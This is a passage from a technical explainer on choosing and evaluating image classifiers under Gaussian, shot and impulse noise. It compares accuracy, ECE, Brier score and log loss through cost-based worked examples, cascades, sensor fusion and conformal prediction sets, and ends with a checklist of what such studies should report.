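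The bootstrap adds to the bias from small bins instead of removing it. For the calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.5 and 100 bins of 400 images, the expected ECE is 0.020, but the bootstrap results centre on about 0.028 because each sample adds new chance errors to those already in the data. The interval would exclude the true value of zero. Using fewer bins reduces the bias, and a simulation can show how large it is. The simulation keeps the network's confidences, marks each answer right or wrong at random with exactly those probabilities, and recalculates ECE many times. An observed ECE within the simulated range is not evidence of miscalibration.

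In *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) derive an interval for the squared calibration error from a bias-corrected estimate. The estimate's sampling variability differs between calibrated and miscalibrated networks, and their method accounts for this and for the error never being negative. In their experiments, the intervals were valid and shorter than those from resampling. The theory relies on large samples, and a pooled set with repeated photographs would still need special treatment.

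Each of these intervals describes a single trained network. Showing that a training method improves calibration under noise also requires training several networks from different random starts, because two runs of the same method can differ by more than either run's interval.

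## Which measure should be used to choose a classifier that will meet noisy images?

The right measure depends on what the user does with the classifier's probabilities. If the user acts on every top-ranked answer and all mistakes are equally bad, only accuracy matters. If the user sends doubtful images to a person, uses the probabilities to calculate expected losses or combines them with other evidence, their values matter too. The best measure is then the average loss from the user's decisions on labelled noisy images. When the losses are unknown or vary between users, the Brier score and NLL are reasonable substitutes. ECE can help to explain why a classifier's decisions lead to high losses, but it doesn't measure those losses.

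### Acting on every answer

A program that files each photograph under the classifier's top-ranked class doesn't use the confidence scores. If every misfiled photograph does the same harm, the expected loss is proportional to the error rate, so the classifier with the highest accuracy also has the lowest expected loss.

The other three measures can mislead this user. The training method in *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* halved ECE on Gaussian noise but barely changed accuracy, so it would hardly improve the filing. Accuracy on clean images can also mislead. Training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise slightly lowered its accuracy on clean photographs but doubled its accuracy under that noise.

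### Sending doubtful images to a person

Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_e$ and abstaining, which means having a person check the image, costs $C_a$. If the network's confidence $c$ is the true chance that its answer is right, accepting the answer has an expected cost of $(1-c)\,C_e$. The user should therefore accept it only if

$$(1-c)\,C_e < C_a, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad c > 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_e}.$$

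The threshold is 0.9 if an error costs 10 times as much as a check, and 0.99 if it costs 100 times as much.

Overconfidence makes the rule accept answers that a person should have checked. Suppose an error costs $10 and a check costs $1. On clean images, 95% of the answers a network gives with 0.95 confidence are right, so accepting one costs $0.50 on average, half the cost of a check. If noise lowers the accuracy of these answers to 70% but their confidence stays at 0.95, the rule still accepts them, at an average cost of $3 each.

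The table shows two invented networks tested, with the same costs, on 1,000 noisy images. Each gives 400 answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other 600 a confidence of 0.5, so it sends those 600 images to a person.

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 400 at 0.95 | 280 | 380 |
| Right answers among the 600 at 0.5 | 300 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Confidence gap | +0.10 | +0.10 |
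| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.259 | 0.169 |
| Top-label log loss | 0.790 | 0.495 |
| Cost of accepted errors | 1,200 | 200 |
| Cost of checks | 600 | 600 |
| Total cost | 1,800 | 800 |

Accuracy, the confidence gap and ECE are the same for both networks, but using P costs more than twice as much as using Q. P is overconfident above the threshold, so 120 of its mistakes go unchecked, whereas Q is overconfident only on answers that a person checks anyway. Having a person check all 1,000 images would cost 1,000, which is less than using P. Q does better on both proper scores, but neither score shows that P is worse than having no classifier.

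Some users can't apply a threshold because their staff can check only a fixed share of the images. They would send staff the images with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the confidences matters. A curve of accuracy against the share of images the network answers suits this case. When the networks answer only their most confident 40%, P is right on 70% of those images and Q on 95%. Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences can greatly change ECE but leaves this curve unchanged.

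### Does accuracy matter more than calibration?

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared accuracy and ECE in an abstention test. The BiT network R152x4 had an error rate 0.08 lower than the smaller R50x1, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. The test varied the share of images on which the networks abstained and the penalty for an error, which went up to 100 times the penalty for abstaining. At abstention rates up to 70%, R152x4 had a lower overall penalty at every ratio of the two penalties.

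The other model families gave the same result. Minderer and colleagues conclude that users in this scenario should choose the most accurate network, regardless of differences in calibration. They also compared two more evenly matched networks, a ResNeXt whose error rate was 0.03 lower and a vision transformer whose ECE was 0.03 lower. The ResNeXt was still the better choice in most practical settings.

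The design of the test limits what it can show about calibration. If a network abstains on a share $r$ of the images and has an error rate of $e(r)$ on the rest, its average cost is

$$r\,C_a + (1-r)\,e(r)\,C_e.$$

When both networks abstain at the same rate, they incur the same penalty for abstaining, so the one with fewer errors among its answers is better whatever the ratio of the error penalty to the abstention penalty. The result depends on accuracy and on the order of the confidences, but not on whether a confidence of 0.9 means 90% accuracy. The test therefore can't detect the kind of harm network P causes when a fixed threshold accepts its overconfident answers.

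The test images were also clean photographs and artistic renditions, not noisy photographs. An ECE difference of 0.009 is small compared with the 0.08 difference between the two training methods in the *Variational Kernel Design* experiment on Gaussian noise. Minderer and colleagues warn that real cost structures are complex and may give different results.

### When noise disrupts the order of the confidences

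A network can also be used in a cascade, where it passes images it classifies with low confidence to a larger network. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a small convolutional network that passed images to a ResNet-18 when its confidence was below 0.7. They scored the choice of images to pass on from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

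On CIFAR-10, this score fell from 0.686 on clean images to 0.35 under noise. The larger network was still much more accurate than the small one under mild noise (84% against 67%), but the poor choice of which images to pass on left the cascade about 19 percentage points less accurate than it could have been. The score covers every possible share of images passed on, so changing the threshold would not raise it. On CIFAR-100, severe noise lowered both networks' accuracy to below 10%, so passing images on no longer helped.

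Mitra and colleagues also tested sequences of images that became gradually more damaged by noise, blur or weather. On the CIFAR-10 sequences, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the kind of damage. The small network should have passed on more images, but the share it passed on fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%.

A person who checks noisy images may have the same problem as the larger network on CIFAR-100. If the noise hides the object, the person will make mistakes too, and the penalty for abstaining should include those mistakes.

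### Feeding probabilities into a cost calculation

The abstention rule uses only the confidence, but other decisions depend on the probabilities of lower-ranked classes. If action $a$ costs $L(a,k)$ when the true class is $k$, the user should choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,L(a,k)$$

Suppose that missing a melanoma does 50 times as much harm as a biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds 1/50, or 0.02, even if "benign" is by far the most likely class. Now suppose a network gives each of 1,000 noisy scans a melanoma probability of 0.015, but 5% of them show melanoma. Because 0.015 is below the threshold, the user orders no biopsies and misses 50 melanomas. This does as much harm as 2,500 biopsies, whereas a biopsy for every scan would have meant only 1,000.

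An error of the same size can also be harmless. If the network had predicted 0.05 and the true share had been 0.085, the user would have ordered the biopsies either way. Calibration error is 0.035 in both cases, and the Brier score penalises both equally, but log loss penalises the harmful error about 2.4 times as much.

If the harm from each kind of error is known, the best measure is the total harm from the classifier's decisions on labelled noisy images. If it isn't known, the full Brier score and NLL are better than accuracy or ordinary ECE, because accuracy ignores the size of the probabilities and ordinary ECE measures calibration only for the top-ranked class. When one class triggers the action, as melanoma does here, a reliability diagram for that class is also useful.

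### Combining probabilities with other evidence

A self-driving car may combine its camera network's probability with a reading from another sensor. If the sensors' errors are independent given what is on the road, Bayes' rule adds the evidence on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Here $p$ is the camera's probability of a pedestrian and $p'$ is the combined probability. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the other sensor's reading is if there is a pedestrian than if there isn't one.

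Suppose the correct camera probability is 0.01 and the other sensor gives a likelihood ratio of 100. The combined probability is about 0.50. If the camera network outputs 0.0001 instead, the combined probability is only 0.01, and the car may not brake. An error of less than one percentage point in the camera's probability cancels strong evidence from the other sensor.

NLL suits this use best because such errors barely change ECE or the Brier score, although a few wrong labels can dominate NLL. The formula fails if the second source is another network given the same noisy image, because the two networks will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding their evidence counts some of it twice.

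### How the Brier score and log loss weigh thresholds

The top-label Brier score and log loss each average the penalty for decisions over many possible thresholds. In the abstention rule, if an error carries a penalty of 1, a threshold of $\theta$ corresponds to a penalty of $1-\theta$ for checking an answer. Accepting a wrong answer therefore adds $\theta$ to the penalty compared with checking it, and checking a right answer adds $1-\theta$ compared with accepting it.

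Now average this avoidable cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight of 2. A wrong answer with confidence $c$ gets through at every threshold below $c$, while a right answer goes to an unnecessary check at every threshold above $c$. Their average costs are

$$\int_0^c 2\theta\,d\theta = c^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_c^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = (1-c)^2,$$

which are the two penalties in the top-label Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the corresponding result for log loss, where the weight is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ instead of 2. The same integrals then give $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong answer and $-\ln c$ for a right one.

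| Threshold | Cost of an error, in checks | Brier weight | Log loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,001 |

Only a tenth of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 0.9, so it is a weak guide to performance when an error is 50 or 100 times as bad as a check. Log loss gives these thresholds much more weight, but it gives as much weight to a threshold of 0.01 as to one of 0.99, and at 0.01 an error is barely worse than a check. Neither score suits a user who knows how much worse an error is than a check and so needs only one threshold.

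The top-label Brier score also leaves out an unavoidable loss. A wrong answer needs a check even if the user knows it is wrong, and averaging that loss over the same thresholds adds 1 for each wrong answer. The average total loss is therefore the top-label Brier score plus the error rate. Leaving out the error rate explains why a network with 5% accuracy could have a better top-label Brier score than a good network on clean images. With it added, the total loss is 0.998 for the 5% network and 0.269 for the good one.

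A user can plot the loss at each threshold instead of averaging. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend this plot, called a Murphy curve, for comparing forecasts of the same event. If one forecast's curve is lower everywhere, that forecast is better under every proper score. In their solar flare example, an American forecast had a lower curve than a Korean one at every threshold.

If the curves cross, the best forecast depends on the costs, and proper scores may rank the forecasts differently. The Korean forecast had a better Brier score than one from Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). But its log score was infinite, against 0.587 for the Dublin forecast, because it gave zero probability to an event that happened.

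### The dispute over proper scores and calibration error

Some researchers prefer proper scores because a forecast that contains no information can have a low ECE. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, report an extreme example, although they favour measuring calibration separately. The table compares two trained ImageNet networks with a uniform guess. The paper's ECE uses the predicted probabilities of all classes, so its values are not comparable with the top-label ECEs given elsewhere.

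| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.804 | 0.316 | 0.938 |
| Vision transformer | 0.851 | 0.389 | 0.652 |
| Uniform guess | 0.001 | 0.003 | 6.908 |

Choosing by ECE alone would mean picking the uniform guess, which has by far the worst NLL. Heiss and colleagues also warn that good average calibration can hide errors that cancel out, and they use NLL to fit their method and to compare it with others.

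Moskvichev and Sejdinovic treat calibration and accuracy as separate properties, so they don't regard the low ECE of the uniform guess as a fault. They object to proper scores because a complex network can achieve a low loss through high accuracy instead of good calibration. A better NLL therefore doesn't show that predictions given a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

Calibration measures can also disagree with one another. In the table, the ResNet has the lower ECE, but the vision transformer is better calibrated according to Moskvichev and Sejdinovic's measure, the conditional kernel calibration error. They designed this measure to depend less on how often a network makes each prediction. When they made ImageNet photographs up to 50% brighter or darker, the transformer consistently scored better on it, while on an older kernel measure, which network scored better depended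 on the brightness. They did not test noise. How often the errors occur does matter to a user, because an overconfident prediction does more harm in total if the network makes it often.

The two sides largely address different questions. Wrong answers and misleading probabilities both harm a user choosing a classifier, so a score can reasonably include both. But calibration has to be shown separately for a user who wants to know whether to trust a confidence of 0.9, or whether recalibration would help. Reporting both parts of a proper score meets both needs.

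In the earlier split of the top-label Brier score, networks P and Q both have an uncertainty of 0.244 because their accuracy is the same. The calibration part is 0.025 for P and 0.017 for Q, while discrimination, for which higher is better, is 0.010 for P and 0.091 for Q. Most of Q's advantage in the score therefore comes from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

Perfect recalibration would lower P's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, below the threshold of 0.9, so the user would check every image at a total cost of 1,000. Q's total would stay at 800. Of the original cost difference of 1,000 between the networks, 800 therefore comes from P's miscalibration and only 200 from Q's better discrimination. The Brier score gives the opposite impression, that discrimination matters more, because it averages over all thresholds, while this user has only one.

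A user who has labelled noisy images for recalibration should recalibrate each network and then compare them on held-out images. A user without labelled noisy images should compare the networks as they are, because their miscalibration will remain when they are deployed.

### Prediction sets under noise

A classifier can give a prediction set, a shortlist of classes that should contain the true one, instead of a single answer. This is useful when a person will make the final choice. The main measure is coverage, the share of images whose set contains the true class. Coverage must be reported with the average set size, because a classifier that always lists all 1,000 ImageNet classes has perfect coverage.

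Conformal prediction is a common way to build such sets. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, applied it to a ResNet-152 with a target coverage of 0.90. They calculated one minus the model's probability for the true class on each of 1,000 clean images, then chose a cutoff so that about 90% of these values were at or below it. The set for a new image includes every class for which one minus its probability is at or below the cutoff.

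The method guarantees the target coverage on average, however poorly calibrated the network is, but only if the new images come from the same distribution as the images used to set the cutoff. On clean images, coverage was 0.901 with an average of 1.8 classes per set. Under Gaussian noise, coverage fell to 0.87 at severity 1 and 0.50 at severity 5.

Long and colleagues also tested methods that widen the sets to allow for a change in the images. On mild motion blur, one method raised coverage from 0.874 to 0.960, but the typical set grew from 1.8 classes to 6.8. The user must decide in advance how large a change to allow for. With that allowance fixed, all the methods got worse as the corruption became stronger.

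*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) gives results for all three types of noise, again with cutoffs fitted on clean images. A set is empty when no class was probable enough to include. The last column is coverage divided by the share of sets that were not empty.

| Noise | Severity | Coverage | Average set size | Share of empty sets | Coverage of non-empty sets |
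|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.509 | 1.27 | 0.201 | 0.64 |
| Shot | 3 | 0.470 | 1.24 | 0.213 | 0.60 |
| Impulse | 3 | 0.502 | 1.31 | 0.188 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian | 5 | 0.096 | 0.64 | 0.545 | 0.21 |
| Shot | 5 | 0.113 | 0.71 | 0.492 | 0.22 |
| Impulse | 5 | 0.113 | 0.67 | 0.523 | 0.24 |

At severity 5, about half the sets were empty, and a user could send those images to a human for checking. But the remaining sets contained the true class less than a quarter of the time, so checking only the images with empty sets would miss many errors. Coverage under Gaussian noise at severity 5 was also only about a fifth of what Long and colleagues found, although both studies used the same kind of cutoff, so coverage in one set-up is a poor guide to coverage in another.

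Average coverage can also be high when the sets almost always miss some classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three networks that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, average coverage was about 0.86, close to the target of 0.90. But 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 0.70, and the worst had zero coverage. With 50 images per class, a class with true coverage of 0.90 would almost never fall below 0.70 by chance. The networks' results on ordinary photographs did not indicate which classes would fail.

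### What to report

A study that compares classifiers on noisy images should give readers enough detail to apply the results to their own decisions.

1. **Noise and severity.** Give separate results for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at each severity, with clean images as severity 0. Any averages should come in addition to these.
2. **Measures.** For each test set, report accuracy, ECE, the full Brier score and NLL, together with the signed confidence gap. Say whether the Brier score is divided by the number of classes.
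3. **Parts of the score.** Split the top-label Brier score into calibration, discrimination and uncertainty, so that readers can see what recalibration could repair.
4. **Bins.** State the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, and how many images the test set contains. In reliability diagrams, place each point at the bin's mean confidence. Lane warns that placing it at the centre of the bin can mislead when the confidences are unevenly spread.
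5. **Recalibration.** Report results before and after recalibration, and say how many images were used to fit it and whether they were clean or noisy. Keep every version of those photographs out of the test set. Minderer and colleagues set aside 20% of the ImageNet validation photographs for this purpose and also excluded their corrupted versions from the tests.
6. **Intervals.** Resample whole photographs, keeping their noisy versions together, and give an interval for the difference between two classifiers as well as for each one. To compare training methods, train each network several times.
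7. **Intended use.** If the costs are known, report the average cost at the user's threshold. If staff can check only a fixed share of images, report accuracy against the share answered. For prediction sets, report coverage, set size and the share of empty sets.
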